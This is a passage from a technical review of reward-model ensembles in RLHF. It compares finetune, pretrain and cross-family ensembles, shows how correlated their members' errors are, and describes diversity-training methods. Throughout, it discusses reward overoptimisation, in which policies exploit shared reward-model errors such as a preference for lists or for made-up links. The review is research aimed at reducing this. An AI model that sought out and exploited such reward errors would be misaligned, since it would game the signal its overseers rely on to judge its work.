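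The task format also affects how many joint failures are counted. Chen gave language models the same 79 science questions in two formats. At least one model answered each question correctly in multiple-choice form, but every model failed ten of them in free-response form. A preference pair has only two options, so a reward model that knows nothing about a topic is still right half the time. Joint failures may therefore look rarer on preference pairs than they are when a policy writes its own responses.

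### Measuring within prompts

Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so only errors that differ between those responses affect the choice. Landesberg (2026) illustrates this with a single judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but the correlation fell to 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both.

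Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference's. The two mostly agreed about which prompts received good responses, but that does not help to choose among four responses to one prompt. Selecting by the judge's score achieved 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. For normally distributed scores, this percentage would equal the correlation, so it would be 47% based on the pooled correlation and 27% based on the within-prompt correlation.

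Part of the remaining shortfall may come from ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of comparisons. Reward models output continuous scores and rarely tie, so the correlation result is more relevant to them than the tie rate.

The same mixing distorts ρ. Suppose the members' errors have variance 1 and ρ = 0.2 within prompts. If the members also share an offset that varies between prompts with variance 1, the pooled ρ is 0.6. The effective number of five members then appears to be 1.5 instead of 2.8, although the offset never changes which response wins. Bradley-Terry training leaves each model's offset for a prompt arbitrary, and if the members' offsets are unrelated, they lower the pooled ρ instead. Centring the errors within each prompt removes both distortions.

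### Measuring on the optimised policy's outputs

Held-out preference pairs contain few of the responses that optimisation produces. Eisenstein and colleagues measured rank agreement on the outputs of policies during training, but without an anchor, rank agreement cannot distinguish shared errors from shared knowledge. Afrin and Shihab used anchors, but measured error covariance on samples from fixed language models. To measure how well an ensemble resists exploitation during reinforcement learning, a developer needs both an anchor and the outputs of a policy trained against that ensemble.

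In the earlier example of a rare mistake, every member scores responses with some feature 2 points too high, and the feature initially appears in one response in a thousand. Suppose each member also has an independent error with a variance of 0.1. As the policy learns to use the feature, the measurements change as follows.

| Share of responses with the feature | Average overstatement | Variance of the shared error | ρ |
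|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 99.9% | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

ρ is close to zero before training, and again at the end, when nearly every response has the feature and the error has become a constant that centring removes. A developer who checks only the first and last policies would conclude that the members err independently, even though every score is too high by 2. It is therefore necessary to measure at several points during training and to report the average overstatement alongside ρ. Scoring the starting policy's responses to the same prompts provides the baseline, because it shows how far the ensemble's scores have risen relative to the anchor's.

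## Do different seeds or data subsets make members' errors less alike?

Developers who want less correlated errors have to make the members differ. The ways that take the least compute are to change the fine-tuning seed or to give each member a different part of the preference data. Pretraining a separate base model for each member takes far more. Researchers test each option by optimising a policy against the ensemble and checking the policy's responses with an outside evaluator.

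### Best-of-n with both kinds of ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues built finetune and pretrain ensembles from their 25 T5 reward models per task and size. Each ensemble had five members and chose the best of 64 summaries on TL;DR or the best of 32 replies on Helpfulness. A larger T5 reward model then scored the chosen response and one from the starting policy. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the chosen response scored higher, for ensembles that averaged their members' scores.

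| Task | Size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, n = 64 | T5-base | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| | T5-large | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| | T5-XL | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, n = 32 | T5-base | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| | T5-large | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| | T5-XL | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The order is the same in all six rows, but the gains are modest, at most 5.8 points. PaLM 2's comparisons for the XL models mostly agree with this order. Ensembles did significantly better than single models on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles beat finetune ensembles on TL;DR, but the two did not differ significantly on Helpfulness.

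In the earlier split of a score into three parts, one part (b) is common to models with the same base and another (f) is specific to one model. Averaging five models with the same base cuts the variance of f to a fifth but leaves the variance of b unchanged, while averaging five with different bases cuts both to a fifth. If the gain is roughly proportional to the variance removed, a finetune ensemble should get the fraction var(f) / (var(b) + var(f)) of a pretrain ensemble's gain.

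The finetune ensemble's share of the pretrain ensemble's gain over single models is close to the fraction of the winner's inflation that same-base models did not share. For TL;DR at the XL size, that fraction was 47%. The evaluator's average scores were 0.585 for single models, 0.695 for the finetune ensemble and 0.831 for the pretrain ensemble, so the finetune ensemble achieved 0.110 of the 0.246 gain, or 45%. The other rows match almost as well.

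| Task | Size | Predicted fraction of the gain | Actual fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | T5-base | 27% | 21% |
| | T5-large | 29% | 23% |
| | T5-XL | 47% | 45% |
| Helpfulness | T5-base | 36% | 38% |
| | T5-large | 48% | 41% |
| | T5-XL | 59% | 60% |

Sharing a base therefore removed more than half of the available gain on TL;DR at every size, and about 40% of it on Helpfulness at the XL size. The fraction of the gain that the finetune ensemble achieves rises with model size on both tasks, because larger T5 reward models vary more with the fine-tuning seed. These figures exclude errors that all 25 models share, many of which the evaluator probably makes too.

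### Reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a policy to near convergence at each of several KL penalty weights. The table shows the average score the evaluator gave to policies trained against a single model or against an ensemble's mean. The results are for the weakest penalty they used on TL;DR, 0.01, and the weakest they used at all three sizes on Helpfulness, 0.025.

| Task | Size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
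|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | T5-base | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| | T5-large | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| | T5-XL | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Helpfulness | T5-base | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| | T5-large | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| | T5-XL | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |

For T5-large on TL;DR, the pretrain ensemble's policy scored 0.61 higher than the single model's, while the finetune ensemble's scored only 0.13 higher. Reducing the penalty below 0.03 allowed more optimisation, which lowered the scores of the single-model and finetune-ensemble policies (from 1.51 and 1.66) but raised the pretrain ensemble's from 1.85 to 2.04.

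Every method fails for T5-base on TL;DR. At the strongest penalty, 0.5, the policies hardly change and all score about −0.96. At the weakest penalty, policies trained against a single model or a finetune ensemble score lower than that, and the pretrain ensemble's policy scores only slightly higher. The penalty matters more than the ensemble here. With the best penalty for each method, the single model scores −0.40, the finetune ensemble −0.39 and the pretrain ensemble −0.34.

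For T5-XL on TL;DR, the two kinds of ensemble tie when their members' rewards are aggregated with the mean. The pretrain ensemble leads by about 0.2 with the median and with the mean minus the standard deviation. Eisenstein and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, so the tie and the lead could both be due to chance.

The two kinds of ensemble did about equally well on XSum/NLI, where Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that optimising for factuality alone lets every reward model favour the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

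### A more optimistic result with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues used only finetune ensembles and reported in 2023 that cautious ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it.

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, in their case one with 7 billion parameters. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five reward models on identical data with different seeds, at sizes of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against them.

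In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the members' scores or penalising their variance led to no overoptimisation, but taking the mean led to some when the labels were noisy.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. The ensembles remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

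Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains, which depend on where the gold scale has its zero. The next table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's response above a single model's, with noisy labels. Here 50% means no gain over a single model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues' table compared against the starting policy.

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
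|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

At 44 million parameters, the variance penalty won 58.2% of best-of-n comparisons and 63.0% of PPO comparisons. Ensembling helped most with the largest reward models, which fits the T5 finding that the fine-tuning seed matters more as models grow.

The seed changed which errors a member made. Among the five individual 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. When a policy was trained against the mean of the five without label noise, the variance between their scores almost tripled, so the policy was moving towards responses that only some members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only about 20% under the variance penalty.

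### Why the two studies differ

The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and judge the policies, so any trait it overrated counted as good. They flipped labels at random, which favoured no particular kind of response. The remaining errors came from small models, limited data and noise, and many of these errors vary with the seed. Human labels also contain consistent leanings that every member learns, such as the slight preference for longer summaries on TL;DR.

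All five members of Coste and colleagues' ensemble trained on the same flipped labels, so they shared that source of error too. The ensemble still gained more with noisy labels than with clean ones, which suggests that the seed influenced how each member fitted the noise.

The studies also measured the tradeoff between reward and KL divergence differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score within a single run, so each point on their curves is a policy partway through training. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such a policy may be underoptimised, because longer training with another penalty could reach a higher reward at the same KL divergence. They therefore trained a separate policy for each penalty weight and compared the final policies. This mostly avoids the effect of learning speed, which partly shapes a curve from a single run.

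Finetune ensembles usually beat single models in both studies. Coste and colleagues did not train a pretrain ensemble, whose members have separate bases, so their experiment could not show how much better one might have done.

### Giving each member different data

Training each member on a different subset of the data is another way to make members differ that takes little extra compute. Coste and colleagues rejected it because training on less data raises the validation loss and worsens performance.

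Gleave and Irving trained each member on a random half of the data. They gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member and kept these weights throughout training, so any two members had about a quarter of the whole dataset in common. These members' disagreement tracked the ensemble's errors slightly better than the disagreement of members trained on all the data, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the number of members mattered more.

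*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used larger subsets, training five GPT-2 reward models of about 300 million parameters, each on a random 90% (144,720 pairs) of Anthropic's public dialogue comparisons. On test pairs, the standard deviation between the members' predicted preference probabilities averaged only 0.04. The test pairs resembled the training data, though, and Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 models also looked interchangeable on such data.

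A simple model shows why subsets may help so little. Suppose what a member learns about some feature is an average over its training comparisons. Its error then comes from having a finite dataset, and we set the variance of that error to 1 for a member trained on all the data. The table compares four ways of dividing the data among five members.

| Data for each member | Variance of one member | ρ | Effective number of members | Variance of the mean |
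|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A random 90% | 1.11 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| A random half | 2.00 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.20 |
| A separate fifth | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Training each member on a separate fifth of the data removes the correlation entirely, but the members' mean is no more accurate than one model trained on all the data, because each member has five times the variance and averaging only cancels that increase. A low ρ therefore helps only if the members are as accurate as before. Neural networks behave less predictably than simple averages, so subsets could help them more, but a developer would have to show the gain over members trained on all the data with different seeds.

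### What a random subset cannot change

A random subset has the same leanings as the full dataset, apart from sampling error, so members trained on random subsets learn more similar biases as the dataset grows. In the earlier example, raters choose a list 53% of the time over an equally good reply in prose, and members learn a bonus of about 0.12 for lists. If the data contain 1,000 such pairs and each member sees a random half, the bonus varies between members with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and about 3% of members would mark lists down. With 10,000 such pairs, the standard deviation falls to 0.02, and only about one member in a billion would do so.

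The dialogue data behind the Helpfulness task contain a bias of this kind. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who collected the data at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that their crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Both halves of a random split would contain many such choices, so the reward models trained on them would both learn to score made-up links highly.

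Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves to test whether policies exploit their reward models. They trained one set of reward models on each half, at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the first-half reward models and scored those policies with the second-half models. The two sets of scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second-half models gave lower scores. This gap was smallest for the largest reward models.

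The divergence shows that policies exploited errors specific to the first half. Bai and colleagues caution that the experiment is inconclusive because both sets of models could fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the base models shared their pretraining data, so the divergence probably understates the reward hacking.

Human comparisons give a rough idea of how much a data split can miss. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of a later policy from different points in its training. The reward model predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers reported. A good part of the gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the training prompts, and errors in the reward model may account for some of the rest.

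Splitting the data by annotator could make members' errors less alike than splitting it at random would. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Bai and colleagues' data. Giving each member the labels of different workers would keep any one worker's habits out of most members, but habits the workers share would remain.

Ensemble members can also be trained directly on annotators' disagreements. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), eight reward models built on Llama 3 8B learned jointly to match the share of annotators who chose each response. Two to four models matched these shares better than any single deterministic model could, and the members' rankings of new responses were distinctly different. Members that share a base can therefore still disagree when they are trained to reflect varied preferences. However, the experiment tested how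 well the ensemble represents differences in taste, and it did not optimise a policy against the members.

Training members on data from different sources can make their errors less alike than training them on random subsets of one dataset, because the sources may have different biases. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) found that public preference datasets express different preferences. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), an image-editing study, the reward model PickScore favoured dim, simple and muted pictures, while training an image generator against another reward model, HPSv2, made the generator's pictures too bright, crowded and vivid. Averaging the preferences of several reward models gave the best results across the study's benchmarks. Random halves of one dataset are unlikely to produce such opposite biases.

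### Is another pretraining run worth the cost?

A pretrain ensemble of five needs five pretraining runs instead of the one a finetune ensemble needs. For T5-XL under best-of-n, four extra fine-tuning runs raised the win rate by 2.0 points on TL;DR and 2.6 on Helpfulness. Replacing the shared base with five separate ones added another 2.7 points on TL;DR and 1.1 on Helpfulness. Separate bases take far more compute, and their benefit on Helpfulness was not distinguishable from chance when PaLM 2 judged the outputs.

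Developers could also use the computing power to pretrain one larger base model. If every run uses the same amount of text, the computation needed for pretraining grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Five T5-base models have 1.1 billion parameters in total, against 770 million for one T5-large. Five T5-large models have 3.9 billion, against 3 billion for one T5-XL. The table compares best-of-n win rates from Eisenstein and colleagues.

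| Pretrain ensemble | One larger model | TL;DR: ensemble / larger model | Helpfulness: ensemble / larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five T5-base | One T5-large | 72.1% / 79.2% | 75.2% / 75.9% |
| Five T5-large | One T5-XL | 85.0% / 85.3% | 79.2% / 77.9% |

One larger model did clearly better than five smaller ones in one of the four comparisons, about equally well in two, and slightly worse in the last. The evaluation may favour the larger model, because the evaluator is a still larger T5 model and could share more errors with it. Under reinforcement learning on TL;DR at the weakest penalty, five T5-large models led to a better policy than one T5-XL (2.04 against 1.73), so separate bases seem to help more when optimisation is strong. Five T5-base models still did far worse than one T5-large.

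Public T5 and Pythia checkpoints now make it unnecessary to pretrain small models from scratch. For larger models, most recent work has looked for versions of a finetune ensemble that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three complete reward models with one model that has three scalar heads. Both versions used 1.3-billion-parameter models from Meta's OPT family, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The model with three heads needed one pass through the data, compared with three for each complete model. The two versions reached similar gold scores under PPO, so separate copies of the layers below the heads brought little benefit in this setting.

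*RewardUQ* describes a penalty that keeps small heads from converging by holding each head's weights near their random starting values. This preserves disagreement where the data do not determine the score. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. It also describes PIRA, which averages one reward model's scores over several evaluation instructions. A single model can still inherit systematic biases, according to *UMM-RM*, and rewording an instruction does not change the base or the labels.

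Averaging the members' weights instead of their scores reduces the compute needed for scoring, because only one model has to run. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) tested this on image classifiers. Networks from separate training runs were more diverse than snapshots from one run, and averaging their weights gave better accuracy, but only when the runs started from the same weights and used similar settings. Weight averaging therefore suits an ensemble fine-tuned from one base but can't be used with separately pretrained bases, whose errors would be less alike.

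## Do different base models make errors independent?

Public checkpoints let a developer vary the base model without pretraining one. One reward model can start from Llama, another from Gemma and a third from Mistral, whose developers chose their own architecture, training text and instruction tuning. Researchers have still found substantial error correlations between model families. Averaging five equally accurate models would cut the error variance to a fifth if their errors were independent, but panels of four to nine models are typically equivalent to about two independent ones.

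### Reward models from three families

Afrin and Shihab audited five public reward models: three DeBERTa models from OpenAssistant, one built on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B. In their first multi-family audit, two small language models, SmolLM2 and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, wrote the responses, and a held-out Llama reward model served as the anchor. The table gives best-of-32 results on 200 test prompts. Each cell lists the SmolLM2 figure first, then the Qwen figure. The ρ column is calculated from the effective number.

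| Panel | Effective number | Implied ρ | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DeBERTa | 1 / 1 | – | 1.19 / 1.27 | 1.80 / 1.72 |
| DeBERTa 1 and 2 | 1.10 / 1.09 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 1.03 / 1.06 | 1.64 / 1.63 |
| DeBERTa 1 and 3 | 1.16 / 1.13 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.72 / 1.44 |
| DeBERTa 1 and 3, Gemma, Mistral | 1.56 / 1.49 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 1.62 / 1.45 |

Four models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. Compared with a single DeBERTa model, they reduced overstatement by 33% and 46% but regret by only 10% and 16%. On the Qwen responses, adding Gemma and Mistral to DeBERTa 1 and 3 did not reduce regret.

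In a rough comparison based on the published figures, the five cross-family pairs in the four-model panel have an average error correlation of about 0.5, against 0.72 to 0.83 for the DeBERTa pairs. This suggests that using a different family makes errors less correlated. But all three DeBERTa models come from one developer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the base model from that of the developer's data and training recipe. Afrin and Shihab draw no conclusion on this question, and they withdrew an earlier finding about it.

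Noise in the anchor looks like shared error and could account for much of the remaining correlation. If four reward models and an anchor gave unrelated scores with a variance of 1, the measured errors would have a variance of 2 and correlate at 0.5, and the panel would have an effective number of 1.6. In the audit, a single DeBERTa model's error variance was 1.80 and 2.07 on standardised scores. If the anchor was standardised in the same way, this model barely agreed with it, and an effective number of 1.5 is close to the 1.6 expected from unrelated scorers. The errors of the DeBERTa pairs correlate well above 0.5, so those models do share more than the anchor's noise.

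The later audit avoids this problem by checking answers to grade-school maths problems exactly. All 31 combinations of the five models scored the same 32 answers per problem. The combination of all five chose a correct answer slightly more often than single models did and overestimated its chosen answer less.

Averaging the five models improved quality only slightly relative to what was possible. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. Choosing by mean score gave a correct answer on 12 of those 44, and choosing by the best single model, itself selected on separate problems, gave one on 9. No weighting rule significantly beat the mean on quality. Every alternative except covariance weighting, which gives less weight to members whose errors overlap, overstated the winner's quality more than the mean did.

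This audit does not settle whether the families matter. Afrin and Shihab average over all panels of the same size, so their average for the ten pairs combines three DeBERTa pairs with seven mixed ones. The study also covers only one task and one weak language model.

### Reward models with one recipe and several bases

The Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested share a training recipe but have different bases. On sycophancy and padded answers, the recipe seemed to matter more than the base, but another test suggested the opposite. The researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model prefers "high" mainly on questions where it also ranks the correct answer first.

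The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model, 0.27 for AllenAI's Llama model, and 0.18 for Skywork's Qwen 8B model. Here the two models with the same base family were more alike than the two with the same recipe, so whether the base or the recipe matters more seems to depend on the bias.

Some errors may also be specific to a family of base models. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher. Reward models from other families would not share that preference, so averaging their scores could dilute it. However, these tests measure each model's error rate separately, so they do not show whether two models make errors on the same responses.

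### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli measured how much errors overlap among language models that act as judges. The panel had two models from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority label.

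The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation (φ) of 0.391, making the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), and on more than half of these they all gave the same wrong label. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

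Being from the same family made little difference to how correlated two models' errors were. The OpenAI pair and the Meta pair had φ values of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.389 across families. The three most correlated pairs were all cross-family, and the highest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. Only two of the 36 pairs were same-family, so the average gap is uncertain, but the cross-family correlation is clearly high.

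Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Going from nine judges to seven would have lowered it to 2.09 at the same φ. The rest of the drop comes from a higher average φ, about 0.44, among the remaining judges. Kohli explains that the best judges concentrate their errors on the same hard items.

Hard items could produce correlated errors without shared training. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average φ fell to 0.06, so human disagreement explains only a small part of the correlation. However, the shuffle would not account for items that are hard for language models but do not divide people.

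The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. A simulation with independent judges of the same accuracy reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Choosing that judge requires labelled answers, which a developer may not have. Weighting votes by accuracy barely helped, which is consistent with the maths audit, where weighting rules did not beat the mean.

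Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The effective number fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Small changes to the prompt wording, label order and sampling temperature barely changed the effective number.

### The same wrong answers across hundreds of models

Nine judges are too few to separate the effects of company, architecture and accuracy. Kim and colleagues used three much larger sets of results:

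- 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions for a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts public models.
- 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions for HELM, a Stanford leaderboard.
- 20 models rated how well CVs matched job advertisements, for 1,800 pairs.

When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 12.7%.

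Kim and colleagues used regressions to see which traits go with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures had a predicted agreement rate of about 40%, already about 27 points above chance. Sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, so sharing both added about 14 points, roughly half as much. Models of similar size also agreed more.

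Accuracy mattered more on HELM than on the Hugging Face data. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, predicted agreement rose by 13.6 points on HELM and 5.0 points on Hugging Face. A shared company added 2.2 points on HELM.

An ensemble of models from different companies could also include nearly the same model twice. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two.

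Goel and colleagues reached a similar result with CAPA, a similarity measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The answers came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two results are not fully independent.

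An ensemble whose members have more correlated errors can still be more accurate. For example, if five members each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their mean has an error variance of 0.44. With a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.7, the mean's error variance is 0.38, but averaging removes only 24% of the members' error variance, compared with 56% in the first ensemble. If reward models' errors also become more correlated as the models improve, averaging will reduce error by less.

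### Why families converge

Developers pretrain their models on much of the same public text, so the models could learn the same associations. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies varied the pretraining text. Kim and colleagues cite work in which researchers translated one model's embeddings into another's, which suggests that separately trained models represent text in similar ways. But that similarity could come from the structure of language itself. Goel and colleagues found that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture behind most language models, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

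Shared preference data has the most direct support as an explanation for correlated errors among reward models with different bases. When Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same comparisons, the models' rankings became more similar. Fein and colleagues found that responses from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models make up much of several public preference collections, including data from Chatbot Arena, so reward models with different bases can learn from comparisons of the same few models' writing. Among language models, Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity after instruction tuning, which also suggests that training after pretraining contributes to correlated errors.

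A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's knowledge and mistakes. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks, and also trained the strong models on correct labels for comparison. The strong model trained on weak labels was right on 42.2% of the questions that the weak model got right and the one trained on correct labels got wrong, so it had evidently learned something from the weak model.

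On questions where only the weak model was wrong, the strong model trained on the weak model's labels still made mistakes 28% of the time. It probably copied some of these mistakes, though training on noisier labels could also have caused them. The experiment shows that one model's labels can shape another's answers, but not how much of the convergence between commercial model families comes from this.

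**Shared questions and answer keys.** Models can also agree on a wrong answer because it is close to the truth, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may be more likely to choose such answers. Incorrect answer keys can make two good models appear to share errors that neither made. If 2% of the keys are wrong and a model answers those questions correctly, they make up 4% of its recorded mistakes when its measured accuracy is 50%, and 20% when it is 90%. Goel and colleagues found only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main cause of the similarity, but this does not rule out faulty keys.

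### From exam questions to reward scores

Multiple-choice questions test knowledge, but many known reward model errors concern length, tone and format. Two studies used tasks closer to a reward model's. Kohli gave the nine judges 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, and Kim and colleagues compared the models' CV ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, with human ratings. The last column below converts each correlation into the effective number of independent members in a five-member panel.

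| Scorers | Task | Average error correlation | Five members are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 1.95 |
| The same judges (Kohli) | RewardBench pairs | 0.44 | 1.81 |
| 20 language models (Kim and colleagues) | CV ratings | About 0.65 | 1.38 |
| Four reward models (Afrin and Shihab) | Scores for responses | 0.52 and 0.56 | 1.62 and 1.54 |

The RewardBench result is the easier of the two to interpret because each pair of responses has a known better one. The panel chose it 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%. The correlation between judges was 0.109 higher within families than across them, about twice the gap on the sentence task. Family may therefore matter more for preferences than for logic, although this again rests on only two same-family pairs of judges.

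The CV figure probably overstates the correlation, because it measures the models' errors against human ratings that are themselves noisy. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.65 if that noise had the same variance as a model's error. The figure also pools ratings across different jobs, which can distort it in the same way as pooling across prompts.

Reward models' errors could be more or less correlated than those of these judges. Many reward models learn from the same public comparisons, a source of shared error that the judges may lack. But differences in training data can produce opposite biases, as with the DeBERTa model that favoured padded answers while four newer models scored them lower. No published study appears to have trained reward models from several families on one preference dataset and measured how often they overrate the same responses.

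A judge from another model family is not a safe reference either, as the earlier results from Goel and colleagues suggested. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models. The effect was larger for models from the same company, but it also appeared across companies.

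## Can members be trained to disagree where it matters?

Members with different seeds, data or base models may not differ on the responses that a policy ends up exploiting. Several methods explicitly train for such differences. Ideally, two members would agree on the labelled preference pairs and disagree about the unfamiliar responses that optimisation could reach. A response that exploited one member would then score badly with the other, and taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement would steer the policy away from it.

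Researchers developed most of these methods for image and text classifiers. They have tested only some of them in the harder setting where a policy optimises against the resulting reward models.

### Rewarding members for being different

Negative correlation learning trains several networks together to predict a number y. Member j minimises

(f_j − y)² − γ(f_j − f̄)²,

where f_j is its prediction, f̄ is the members' mean, and γ sets the reward for standing apart from that mean. At γ = 0 the members train independently. At γ = 1 the average of their losses equals the squared error of the mean, by Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, so the members train as if they were one large model. The original version penalised correlation between the members' errors, which is equivalent up to a scaling factor, as Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner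 Collusion*, explain.

Reward models can also be trained independently or jointly, although a preference label gives no target score. If d_j is the margin by which member j prefers the response the rater chose, and d̄ is the average margin across members, then independent training minimises the average of −log σ(d_j) over the members, and joint training minimises −log σ(d̄). Jeffares and colleagues define an ensemble's diversity as the first loss minus the second.

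Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, reward differences between the members' weights instead of their scores. Their five members share a frozen base model, and each adds its own low-rank adapters, which are products of two small matrices, B and A. The rows of A determine which directions of the hidden state an adapter reads. Zhai and colleagues stack the five members' A matrices into one and maximise

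log σ(d̄) + λ‖A‖\*/‖A‖_F,

where ‖A‖\* is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and λ sets the weight of the diversity term. If two members each have a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

Training adapters to read different directions may not make them score unfamiliar responses differently, since two perpendicular directions can both carry information about list format.

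The diversity term raised held-out accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0% on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, with Llama 2 7B as the base. Accuracy stayed at 69.7% on TL;DR, with a 350-million-parameter base.

Zhai and colleagues also optimised policies against these ensembles on TL;DR. With ordinary adapters, the spread between members rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, after which it barely distinguished good summaries from those of over-optimised policies. With the diversity term, the spread rose gradually, which made it a better indicator of over-optimisation. But a policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean reward still over-optimised significantly. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from the reward eliminated over-optimisation across four seeds.

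The final comparison was with a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so it does not show how much the diversity term contributed beyond the penalty. For TL;DR, the researchers also relabelled the data with the gold model that judged the policies. As in Coste and colleagues' study, this hides any bias that human labels would have given every member.

### Members that differ without helping

A loss that depends only on the mean of the members' scores can be low even when each member is useless on its own. Suppose two reward models score one preference pair.

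| Margins of the two members | Loss of the mean | Average of the members' losses | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
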